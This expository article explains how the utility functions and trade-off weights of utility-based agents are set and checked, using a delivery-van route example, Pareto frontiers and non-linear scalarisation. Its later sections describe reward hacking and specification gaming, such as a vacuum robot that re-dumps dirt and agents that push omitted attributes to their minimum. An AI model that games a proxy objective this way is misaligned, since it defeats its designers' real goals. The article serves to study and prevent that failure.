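# Testing and validating the utility functions and trade-off weights of utility-based agents

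## Utility-based agents and the parts of a utility function

A utility-based agent is an artificial agent that scores the possible outcomes of its actions with a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected score. The function gives each outcome, or each whole course of events, a single number, which is higher for better outcomes. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), gives the usual textbook account, using an automated taxi as the example. A goal-based agent only checks whether an outcome meets the goal, so it treats all routes to the passenger's destination alike, while a utility-based agent can also rank them by speed, safety, reliability and price.

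Russell and Norvig describe two situations in which goals alone are not enough to guide an agent. First, goals such as speed and safety may conflict, in which case the utility function specifies the trade-off. Second, the agent may have several goals and be uncertain of reaching any of them, so it has to weigh its chance of reaching each goal against that goal's importance.

Both situations occur in a small invented example. A delivery van can take either of two routes to the same address. Route A takes 30 minutes and leads to 1 collision per million trips. Route B takes 24 minutes and leads to 3 collisions per million trips. The van's utility function is

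utility = −(minutes) − C × (probability of a collision),

where C is the cost of one collision, expressed in minutes of driving.

| Route | Travel time | Collisions per million trips | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 1 | −30 − C/1,000,000 |
| B | 24 minutes | 3 | −24 − 3C/1,000,000 |

Better data can correct the times and collision rates, which are estimates about roads, but C is a judgement about what matters. Once the other numbers are set, the van's choice depends only on C.

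### Attributes, scales and weights

An attribute is one measured aspect of an outcome that the utility function counts. The van has two, but a self-driving car needs many more. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on people outside the car. The designer has to find all of these attributes, express each as a number and combine the numbers into a single score.

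Each attribute also needs a scale that converts amounts into value. The van's scale for time is a straight line, so the thirtieth minute counts as much as the first. That assumption would be a poor one for a van carrying ice cream. Money is the standard example of a curved scale. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than toss a coin for two million or nothing, although the average payout is the same, so for them the second million adds less value than the first.

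A weight is the number that multiplies an attribute before the function adds the attributes up. The usual rule of combination is a weighted sum:

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a standard form of this sum in the *Preferences and Utility* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Each uᵢ is 0 at the attribute's worst value and 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1. An attribute's weight is then the utility gained by moving that attribute from its worst value to its best while the others stay fixed. A weight of 0.6 on travel time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the times range from 24 to 30 minutes or from 10 minutes to three hours.

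A designer can build the weights into the scales and do without separate weights. *Separability*, a text on value functions, gives the example of choosing a flat by size, location and price. The scale for size can combine in one number how pleasant 200 square metres would be and how much size matters compared with price. The van's formula is a mixed case, in which time and collision probability stay in their raw units and have weights of 1 and C. If the designer recorded time in seconds, the weight on time would have to fall to 1/60 for the van to behave as before.

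The quantity that survives all such changes of unit is the exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute the agent will give up for one unit of another. C is an exchange rate already, since it converts collisions into minutes. In other functions the reader has to work it out. Course slides by Bruda (2023) contain the formula

V = −10⁴ × noise − cost − 10¹² × deaths,

with noise as the number of people who suffer from it, cost in dollars, and deaths as a rate. At these weights, sparing one person the noise is worth $10,000, and lowering the death rate by 0.001 is worth a billion dollars. The slides also list two options with the same death rate of 0.06. One costs $4.6 billion and exposes 20,000 people to noise; the other costs $4.2 billion and exposes 70,000. The cheaper option saves $400 million, but the formula charges $500 million for the extra 50,000 people, so the dearer option wins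 by $100 million. The weights in their raw form conceal all this. A weight of 10¹² looks a hundred million times as important as a weight of 10⁴, mostly because the death rate is a very small number and the count of people a large one.

A weighted sum also assumes that a given change in one attribute is worth the same whatever the values of the others. Poole and Mackworth call this condition additive independence and regard it as often false. In their example of a travel agent program, a flight and a hotel room for the same day are complements. Each is worth little without the other, so together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Two outings on the same day are usually substitutes, because a tourist who has enjoyed one gets less from the second. No choice of weights captures either pattern. The designer needs terms that score several attributes jointly, and *Artificial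 Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that eliciting such terms from people takes much more work than eliciting a plain sum. For the van, the sum is reasonable as long as a collision is about equally bad on a quick trip and a slow one.

### Uncertain outcomes

The van never experiences "3 collisions per million trips". On any one trip it either has a collision or does not. If the trip takes m minutes and p is the probability of a collision, a trip without a collision has utility −m and a trip with one has utility −m − C. The expected utility is the average of these two, with each counted in proportion to its probability:

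(1 − p)(−m) + p(−m − C) = −m − pC

This is the formula in the table. (It ignores the chance that a collision also makes the trip longer; C can include that delay.)

Decision theory offers a justification for averaging utilities in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth prove that any agent whose preferences meet six conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. The conditions include being able to compare any two outcomes, having preferences that never form a cycle, and favouring a larger chance of the better outcome over a smaller one. The proof also gives the numbers a concrete meaning. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the utility of any outcome in between is its indifference point, the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the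 best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Health services in several countries use a scale of this type, the quality-adjusted life year, to compare treatments. A year of healthy life scores 1, death scores 0, and a state of health worse than death can score below 0.

Using 0 and 1 as the end points is a convention. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every utility, changes no decision. If a is positive, the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so the action with the highest expected utility stays the same. The van therefore chooses the same route with weights of 1 and C as with weights of 60 and 60C. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so a single number, C, is enough to describe the van's trade-off.

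Other changes to the numbers can change the agent's choices when risk is involved, even if they preserve the order of sure outcomes. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of dollars it receives. It is then indifferent between a sure million and a coin toss for two million or nothing. If the designer replaces each amount with its square root, the agent still prefers more money to less, but the sure million now scores 1,000 and the coin toss averages about 707.

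### Rewards, costs and whole trips

Many agents receive their scores one step at a time. A reward function scores each step of behaviour, given the state before it, the action and the state after it. A trajectory is one complete course of events, from a starting state through the agent's actions to the end, and its utility is the sum of the rewards along it. Knox and colleagues write this as

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

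where τ is the trajectory, R is the reward function, and s and a are the state and the action at each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation, and the score of a policy is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy produces, each counted by its probability.

The van's utility function in the table is the sum of its rewards: −1 for every minute on the road and −C when a collision occurs. A trip without a collision has a utility of −30 on route A and −24 on route B.

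Utility has different names in different fields. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, call the sum of rewards over a trajectory the return. Engineers in motion planning and control theory minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A planner that minimises "minutes plus C times collisions" has the van's utility function. A cost function and its matching reward function therefore have the same faults, and a method that finds a fault in one will find it in the other. Knox and colleagues prefer to examine functions over whole trajectories because they judge the consequences easier to see there.

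Adding a constant to the utility of every trajectory is harmless, but adding a constant to the reward at every step usually is not, because it is added more times over a longer trajectory. Suppose a programmer wants to avoid negative rewards and adds 2 to the van's reward for each minute, so that every minute now earns +1. An uneventful trip on route A then scores 30 and one on route B scores 24. The slower route now scores higher, and a van free to choose any route would score higher still by driving around all day.

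### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is what the designer or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the written or learned function that the agent optimises in its place. In the third edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift. A rational agent can maximise that measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. This behaviour, which scores well on the proxy but defeats its purpose, is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Their remedy is to reward the desired state of the environment, for instance with one point for each clean square of floor at each moment.

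In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks and sorted them into three kinds by how they depart from the true objective. They illustrate each kind with an example from road traffic management.

Misweighting occurs when a proxy includes the right attributes but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the true objective combines commuting time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will lead to too much pollution. The van has this fault if its designer sets C too low or too high.

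A proxy can also measure the right thing by the wrong quantity, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological error. Congestion might mean long commutes or low average speed, and a policy that improves one can worsen the other. The van would have this fault if it counted kilometres instead of minutes, or sudden braking instead of collisions. The danger is greatest where nobody can observe the thing itself. The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives two examples. Schools infer a teacher's effectiveness from students' ratings, and courts use rearrests to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime.

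The remaining kind of error is one of scope, where the proxy measures the right quantity over too narrow a domain. If a city monitors speed only on highways because monitoring all its roads is too expensive, it may push congestion onto local streets. A van whose collision statistics covered only main roads would treat every side street as perfectly safe.

The boundaries are not always sharp. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic policy that ignores political cost as an ontological error, but one could also describe a missing attribute as an attribute with a weight of zero. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. A better value of C fixes a misweighted van, but no value of C can make up for collision data that omit the side streets, so someone has to collect the missing data.

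### Two separate questions about an agent

Russell and Norvig distinguish the utility function, which is internal to the agent, from the performance measure, the external standard by which people judge the agent's behaviour. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility also does well by the performance measure. Testers therefore have to check both whether the agent maximises its utility function and whether that function agrees with the performance measure.

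Whether an agent maximises its utility function depends on search, planning, learning and computing power. A van that overlooks a better route fails to maximise its function, but one that finds the best route under a badly chosen C can still take the wrong route. Evidence that an agent optimises well therefore doesn't show that its utility function is right. Nor does meeting the six conditions in Poole and Mackworth's proof, since they don't restrict what an agent values, and an agent can satisfy them all while pursuing something that nobody wants.

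Testing and validating a utility function means determining whether it is the right one. This is difficult partly because the true objective may differ from person to person. Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, nearby residents and the wider public among those with an interest in how a car drives, and expect the proper balance of these interests to vary between regions. The quality-adjusted life year raises a similar dispute. Most sighted people would give a year of blindness a low score, which implies that the lives of blind people are worth less.

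Poole and Mackworth nevertheless argue for writing utilities down, because people can then inspect them and object. In their example, officials must decide how much to spend on protecting schools against earthquakes, and many are reluctant to weigh money against children's lives. Those who avoid stating the trade-off still make one, and they tend to undervalue the lives. Similarly, whichever route the van takes implies something about C, even if nobody has written C down.

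## How a wrong weight leads to a wrong action

In the van example, route A (30 minutes, 1 collision per million trips) has a higher utility than route B (24 minutes, 3 collisions per million) when

−30 − C/1,000,000 > −24 − 3C/1,000,000,

which simplifies to C > 3,000,000. Counting a million trips gives the same figure. Taking A every time costs 6 million extra minutes and prevents 2 collisions, so each prevented collision costs 3 million minutes. For any two routes, the break-even value of C is the extra time on the safer route divided by the reduction in collision probability.

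Suppose the people affected would put C at 10 million minutes, but the designer enters 1 million.

| C, in minutes | Utility of A | Utility of B | Van's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −31 | −27 | B |
| 3 million | −33 | −33 | Either |
| 10 million | −40 | −54 | A |

The van takes B on every trip. Because the same error affects every decision, it never averages out, and a million trips result in 2 more collisions than they would with the correct weight.

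A wrong estimate can produce the same behaviour as a wrong weight. If C were correct at 10 million but the van estimated only 1.2 collisions per million trips for B, B would score −36 and still beat A. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes how to tell the two faults apart, using the example of a robot that destroys a vase. If the robot stores only total scores, its owners learn that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, which explains little. If it stores a separate score for each objective, they may learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. They can then ask whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave a small risk too much weight.

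### The price inside a weight

The break-even value of C can be converted to money using a value for travel time. A 2026 comparison by Caltrans, California's transport department, lists two values for an hour of a vehicle's travel time, $22.85 in the state's model and $29.15 in federal guidance. Three million minutes is 50,000 hours, so the break-even price of a collision is about $1.14 million at the state value and $1.46 million at the federal one. The designer's 1 million minutes amount to about $381,000 or $486,000, even if the designer never thought of C as a price.

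The choice between the two hourly values can decide the route. If a designer prices a collision at $1.3 million, C is about 3.4 million minutes at the state value and 2.7 million at the federal value, so the van takes route A in one case and route B in the other.

Stating the price also lets people compare it with prices used elsewhere. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. This is the total a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. At the federal value of time, the break-even price of a collision is about a tenth of the $14.2 million. If deaths were the only harm, route A would be the better choice whenever there was more than about one death per ten collisions, and the designer's C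 would be right if there was one death per 29. Injuries and damage add to the cost of a collision, so the true C is higher than deaths alone suggest.

Hayes and colleagues object to leaving such trade-off weights to engineers. An engineer who writes a single reward function for a reservoir is guessing both what the government responsible for it would prefer and how each weight will affect its operation.

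### Sudden changes in behaviour

Each increase of 1 million in C lowers the utility of route A by 1 and that of route B by 3. The two utilities are equal when C is 3 million, so the van takes route B below that value and route A above it. Raising C from 1 million to 2.9 million therefore has no effect on the van's behaviour, while raising it from 2.9 million to 3.1 million switches the van to route A and cuts the collision rate by two thirds.

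*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that this pattern holds for weighted sums in general. Plotted against a weight, the best available score is a series of connected straight segments, and the agent changes its policy at the corners. The score does not jump there, so a designer who watches only the score can miss the change. Near a corner, a wrong choice loses little utility. The loss grows as the true weight moves away from the break-even value, and with a true C of 10 million it is 14 minutes per trip.

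Changing a weight is an unreliable way to steer an agent. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the weight on a power station's output need not double the output. *SURF* (2026) addresses a related problem in methods that solve a task repeatedly with different weights. Their solutions tend to cluster in some parts of the Pareto frontier and cover other parts thinly. The frontier is the set of options that cannot improve on one attribute without getting worse on another.

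Designers can use break-even values to decide how large a weight may safely be. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which look up documents to answer questions. The reward is the answer's score plus α times a measure of progress in finding the right documents. Both measures run from 0 to 1. With α at 0.25, the retrieval bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores zero. With α above 1, an answer scoring zero with perfect retrieval could outrank a correct answer with none. Even at 0.25, the bonus can reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25. The researchers therefore tried several values of α on 2,617 pairs of saved attempts with unequal answer scores and counted how often the bonus reversed their order.

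### Errors that stay hidden

A wrong weight does no harm as long as the agent still ranks the best available option first. Suppose the van originally has to choose between route A and an old road that takes 28 minutes and has 5 collisions per million trips. The break-even value between them is only 500,000 minutes, so the van takes A with the designer's C of 1 million, just as it would with the correct 10 million. Then route B, a bypass, opens, and the van switches to it the same day, although its utility function hasn't changed. The van's good record on the old roads had shown only that C exceeded 500,000.

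In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, Malerba and Mannion note that different utility functions can share the same optimal policy and that it is hard to determine when they do. In new situations, those functions can lead to different actions. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. They propose that the system recognise its uncertainty about the trade-off and either call a responsible person or shut down safely, but they concede that there may be no time for either if the parrot flies straight into the production line.

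The weights don't affect the choice when one option is better on every attribute. A road that took 22 minutes and had 0.5 collisions per million trips would beat both A and B at any positive weights. This relation is called Pareto dominance. Roijers and colleagues define it slightly more broadly, so that an option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Designers can discard a dominated option before anyone has settled the weights. The dominant road might still be the wrong choice if it were worse on something the function leaves out, such as noise. A bad weight can also go unnoticed for years while one option dominates. If roadworks then close the 22-minute road, the van has to choose between A and B again, and C affects which one it picks.

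### Compromises that no weights select

So far, some value of C has always produced the right route, but in other problems every set of weights fails. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different needs. Suppose the sites score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), where each number is the amount of a mineral divided by the largest amount of that mineral at any site. Let w be the weight on the first mineral and 1 − w the weight on the second.

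| Site | Scores | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mineral only | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both minerals | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second mineral only | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The mixed site always scores 0.4. The other two score w and 1 − w, which add up to 1, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. The agent therefore won't choose the mixed site under any pair of non-negative weights, although no other site dominates it. If a designer sees the agent neglecting the second mineral and raises that mineral's weight, the agent will eventually switch sites and neglect the first. If the mixed site scored 0.6 for each mineral, the agent would choose it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

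A graph of the scores explains the difference. For given weights, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and a higher total moves the line outwards. The agent picks the last option that the line touches as it moves. The mixed site, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below the straight line joining (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the moving line always passes it before it has passed both ends. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for the already well-known general result that weighted sums can find points in all parts of a Pareto frontier only if the frontier is convex, meaning that it has no inward dents. Roijers and colleagues call the set of policies that win under some weights the convex hull, and the mixed site is on the Pareto frontier but not in that set.

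Whether this is a fault depends on what the owner wants. If the company sells its minerals on an open market, the right rule is a weighted sum with prices as the weights. At equal prices, 0.4 of each mineral brings in less than 1 of either, and an owner who needs both can sell some of one to buy the other. Hayes and colleagues also expect utility to be linear for goods that people can buy and sell freely. The weighted sum is the wrong rule for an owner who has to supply both minerals and cannot trade.

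The company could also toss a coin to choose between the two extreme sites. Its average result would then be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the mixed site on both minerals. Roijers and colleagues show that such mixtures of policies from the convex hull can match or beat every policy on the frontier. By their analysis, a designer needs the full Pareto frontier only if the combining rule may be non-linear and the agent is not allowed to randomise. They add that tossing a coin may be unacceptable in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

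The coin toss also helps only if averages matter. Suppose the owner's utility is the smaller of the two scores. Applied to the average result, this rule gives the coin toss 0.5. But each run yields all of one mineral and none of the other, so the utility is 0 every time, while the mixed site reliably gives 0.4. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose average journey matters if the employer lets early days make up for late ones, but whose every journey matters by itself if the employer fines each late arrival. With a weighted sum, the utility of the average result always equals the average utility of the individual runs.

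Experiments suggest that dents in the frontier matter in some tasks and hardly matter in others. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that adapt to stated preferences, reports that weighted sums approximate dented frontiers poorly. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the same criticism of fixed weights in language model training, and changes the weights during training instead. However, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that doesn't need a convex frontier, in an experiment on reducing bias in predictions. The two methods produced very similar frontiers, though the weighted sums needed more weight settings to cover theirs.

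### One number without a weighted sum

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, and that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations cannot reach the concave parts of a Pareto frontier.

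That answer still allows a single number produced by some other rule. For example, taking the smaller of each site's two scores gives the mining sites 0, 0.4 and 0, so the compromise site scores highest. Poole and Mackworth's proof also supports using one number, since none of its six conditions requires the utility to be a weighted sum of attributes.

The Tchebycheff function is a more flexible rule. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal on each attribute and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The option's score is the largest weighted shortfall, so lower scores are better. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the mixed site scores 0.3 and the other two score 0.5. The full version adds a very small multiple of the total shortfall, which separates options that would otherwise tie. Roijers and colleagues report that, under this rule, every policy on the Pareto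 frontier is optimal for some choice of weights.

With a non-linear rule, designers can no longer score each step separately and add up the results. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal is (3, 3), and an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. Its total is (3, 3), so it has no shortfall. If the designer applies the rule to each step instead, each step has a weighted shortfall of about 1.5, and the perfect trajectory appears to fall short by about 3.

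The best next action may also depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose utility is again the smaller of the two totals, and the agent can now earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that already has (3, 3) should take (4, 4), which raises its utility to 7. An agent with (5, 0) should take (0, 5), which raises its utility to 5 rather than 4. Standard learning methods rely on adding up rewards and ignore what the agent has already collected. Malerba and Mannion addressed this by giving their agent a running total for each objective and rewarding it at each step for the change in utility. These changes add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, but the agent has to track more information.

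*GraphAllocBench* found that a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function was the most robust of the rules it tested on strongly dented frontiers. The ideal point was not known in advance, so the agent had to use an estimate that changed during training. Non-linear rules do not guarantee good results either. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared multi-objective learning algorithms in simple simulated environments and concluded that rules for combining objectives into one number often approximate the frontier poorly.

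Some preferences cannot be represented by a single number. Vamplew and colleagues cite lexicographic orderings, in which one objective has absolute priority. A van with such an ordering would never accept a higher collision risk to save time, and would compare times only when the risks were equal. With any finite C, however, the van would accept a small enough increase in risk to save a minute. For a fixed list of routes, a large enough C still gives the same ranking as the lexicographic ordering.

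Designers who want strong protection for one attribute can set a limit instead of a weight. Malerba and Mannion suggest that users may find a threshold of zero car crashes easier to understand than a weight of −1.5 on a crash. The van's limit would have to be above zero, since every route carries some risk. With a limit of 2 collisions per million trips, the van chooses route A without needing a value for C. But under this limit 1.9 collisions and 0.1 are equally acceptable, and 2.1 is unacceptable however much time the route saves, so the limit needs as much justification as a weight.

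### Attributes that interact

Weighted sums also fail when attributes interact, as complements and substitutes do. Suppose the van carries bricks on some days and fresh fish on others, and a minute's delay costs five times as much with fish. With C at its correct value of 10 million, the extra collisions on route B cost 20 and the extra time on route A costs 6 with bricks and 30 with fish. The van should therefore take A with bricks and B with fish. A single weight on time sends it the same way with both loads. Adding a separate term for the type of cargo changes nothing, because the cargo is the same on both routes and the term adds the same amount to each. The designer needs a term that multiplies the two:

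utility = −(minutes) − 4 × (minutes) × f − C × (probability of a collision),

where f is 1 for fish and 0 for bricks.

*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) states additive independence, the condition for simply adding attributes, in terms of gambles. A person's preference between two gambles must depend only on the probabilities of each attribute taken separately, not on how the attributes occur together. A designer can test this by offering the van's operator two gambles. The first gives an equal chance of late fish or punctual bricks, and the second gives an equal chance of late bricks or punctual fish. Both contain a 50% chance of a delay and a 50% chance of fish, so under additive independence the operator would be indifferent. If a 20-minute delay carries a penalty of 100 with fish and 20 with bricks, the average penalty is 50 for the first gamble and 10 for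 the second. The operator will therefore prefer the second, which violates additive independence.

The same pair of gambles shows why the condition leads to a sum. Let x and y be levels of two attributes, and x₀ and y₀ fixed reference levels. A person who is indifferent between an equal chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) and an equal chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y) has a utility function with

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

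Setting u(x₀, y₀) to zero leaves u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), a function of x plus a function of y. The converse also holds, because the average of such a sum depends only on the separate probabilities of x and y.

A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the level of the other. Delay meets it here. The operator ranks gambles on delay in the same order with either cargo, even though more is at stake with fish. If two attributes are each utility independent of the other, their joint utility has the form

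u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the separate scales and the k's are constants. The constant k₃ is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero for attributes that simply add up. With two attributes, the designer has only one extra constant to set. With ten, there are already 45 pairs to consider.

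## Why stronger optimisation makes errors in the objective worse

So far the van has had only two or three roads to choose from. An agent with more options can find ones that a wrong weight misjudges badly. Suppose now that the van always takes the same 20-kilometre road but picks its own speed. The correct C is again 10 million minutes, and the designer has again entered 1 million.

| Speed | Travel time | Collisions per million trips | Proxy utility (C = 1 million) | True utility (C = 10 million) |
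|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 40 minutes | 0.2 | −40.2 | −42 |
| 40 km/h | 30 minutes | 0.5 | −30.5 | −35 |
| 50 km/h | 24 minutes | 1 | −25 | −34 |
| 60 km/h | 20 minutes | 2 | −22 | −40 |
| 70 km/h | 17 minutes | 4 | −21 | −57 |

Both utilities rise with speed up to 50 km/h. A van with a speed limiter set at 50 would therefore drive exactly as the people affected want, and its record would seem to confirm the designer's weight. Without the limiter, the van drives at 70, which is worse for those people than the slowest speed in the table.

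Each increase in speed saves less time per extra collision than the one before. Going from 30 to 40 km/h saves about 33 million minutes for every extra collision, and going from 40 to 50 saves 12 million. The next two steps save only 4 million and 1.5 million. The first two steps are worthwhile under both weights, but the last two are worthwhile only under the designer's. Nearly any weight would justify the improvements that save the most time per collision, so a proxy can seem correct until the agent has made all of them.

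Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high score from a proxy learned from examples goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the agent towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are unreliable. Even errors that cancel out on average do harm, because the highest-scoring option is more likely than the others to owe part of its score to a favourable error.

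Researchers call the general pattern Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the score without adding knowledge.

### Attributes missing from the proxy

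Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that leave out some of the attributes people care about. In their model, people's utility rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The attributes share limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent keeps improving the proxy until it reaches or approaches its maximum.

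If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been final. The argument holds for any weights inside the proxy, so adjusting them cannot protect an omitted attribute.

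A minimum value may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when people are certain to end up badly off. Whatever level of utility is set as the lowest acceptable, full optimisation of an incomplete proxy will end below it under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, if utility is the sum of what each attribute contributes and each attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it takes. Without it, an agent could fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while people's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

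Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table shows one possible course of the optimisation, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each value.

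| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises by a quarter, then falls below its starting value. In the same example, if the agent gives diversity and well-being a fifth of their proper weight, it stops near (6.9, 6.9, 1.4, 1.4), where true utility is 16.6, still slightly above the start. If it gives them a tenth, true utility ends at 15.5, below the start.

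One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because there are many omitted attributes and most are unknown.

The other is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that counts the attributes people currently care about most. These are the attributes where a unit of resources adds the most utility. In the example, a unit spent on an attribute with value s adds 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for the others, so the two-attribute proxy is right for now. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal and moving resources between attributes can't raise utility, so people should switch the agent off. The method works only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able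 to change its proxy. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

### When two reward functions can never disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and any change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

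Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy values each at 1. The proxy then ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another only if the first contains more rooms, and with these values a set with more rooms is always worth more. The proxy is therefore unhackable, even though its weights are wrong. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy is hackable, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

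Even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. The proxy gives cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen the same value, 1. A 90% chance of cleaning the kitchen therefore earns 0.9 on the proxy, which ranks it below cleaning the attic for certain. This ranking is wrong, because the true value is 1.8 for the 90% chance of cleaning the kitchen and only 1 for the attic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that randomises can adjust those frequencies by small amounts in many directions.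 If the two functions imply different exchange rates, some small adjustment raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

This is a strict standard, because the theorem treats small errors in the same way as disastrous ones. Suppose the van can choose at random among route A, route B and the old 28-minute road, with any probabilities. If the true C is 10 million minutes and the designer enters 9.9 million, the proxy is hackable, because some changes that save 9.95 million minutes per extra collision will raise the proxy's score but lower true utility. The net loss to people from each such collision is only 50,000 minutes, which is small beside the 10 million at stake.

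The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward function. A particular designer's proxy may still be hackable, as in the example of the cleaning robot with the valuable kitchen.

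They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find while improving the proxy, just as a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

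### The turning point and early stopping

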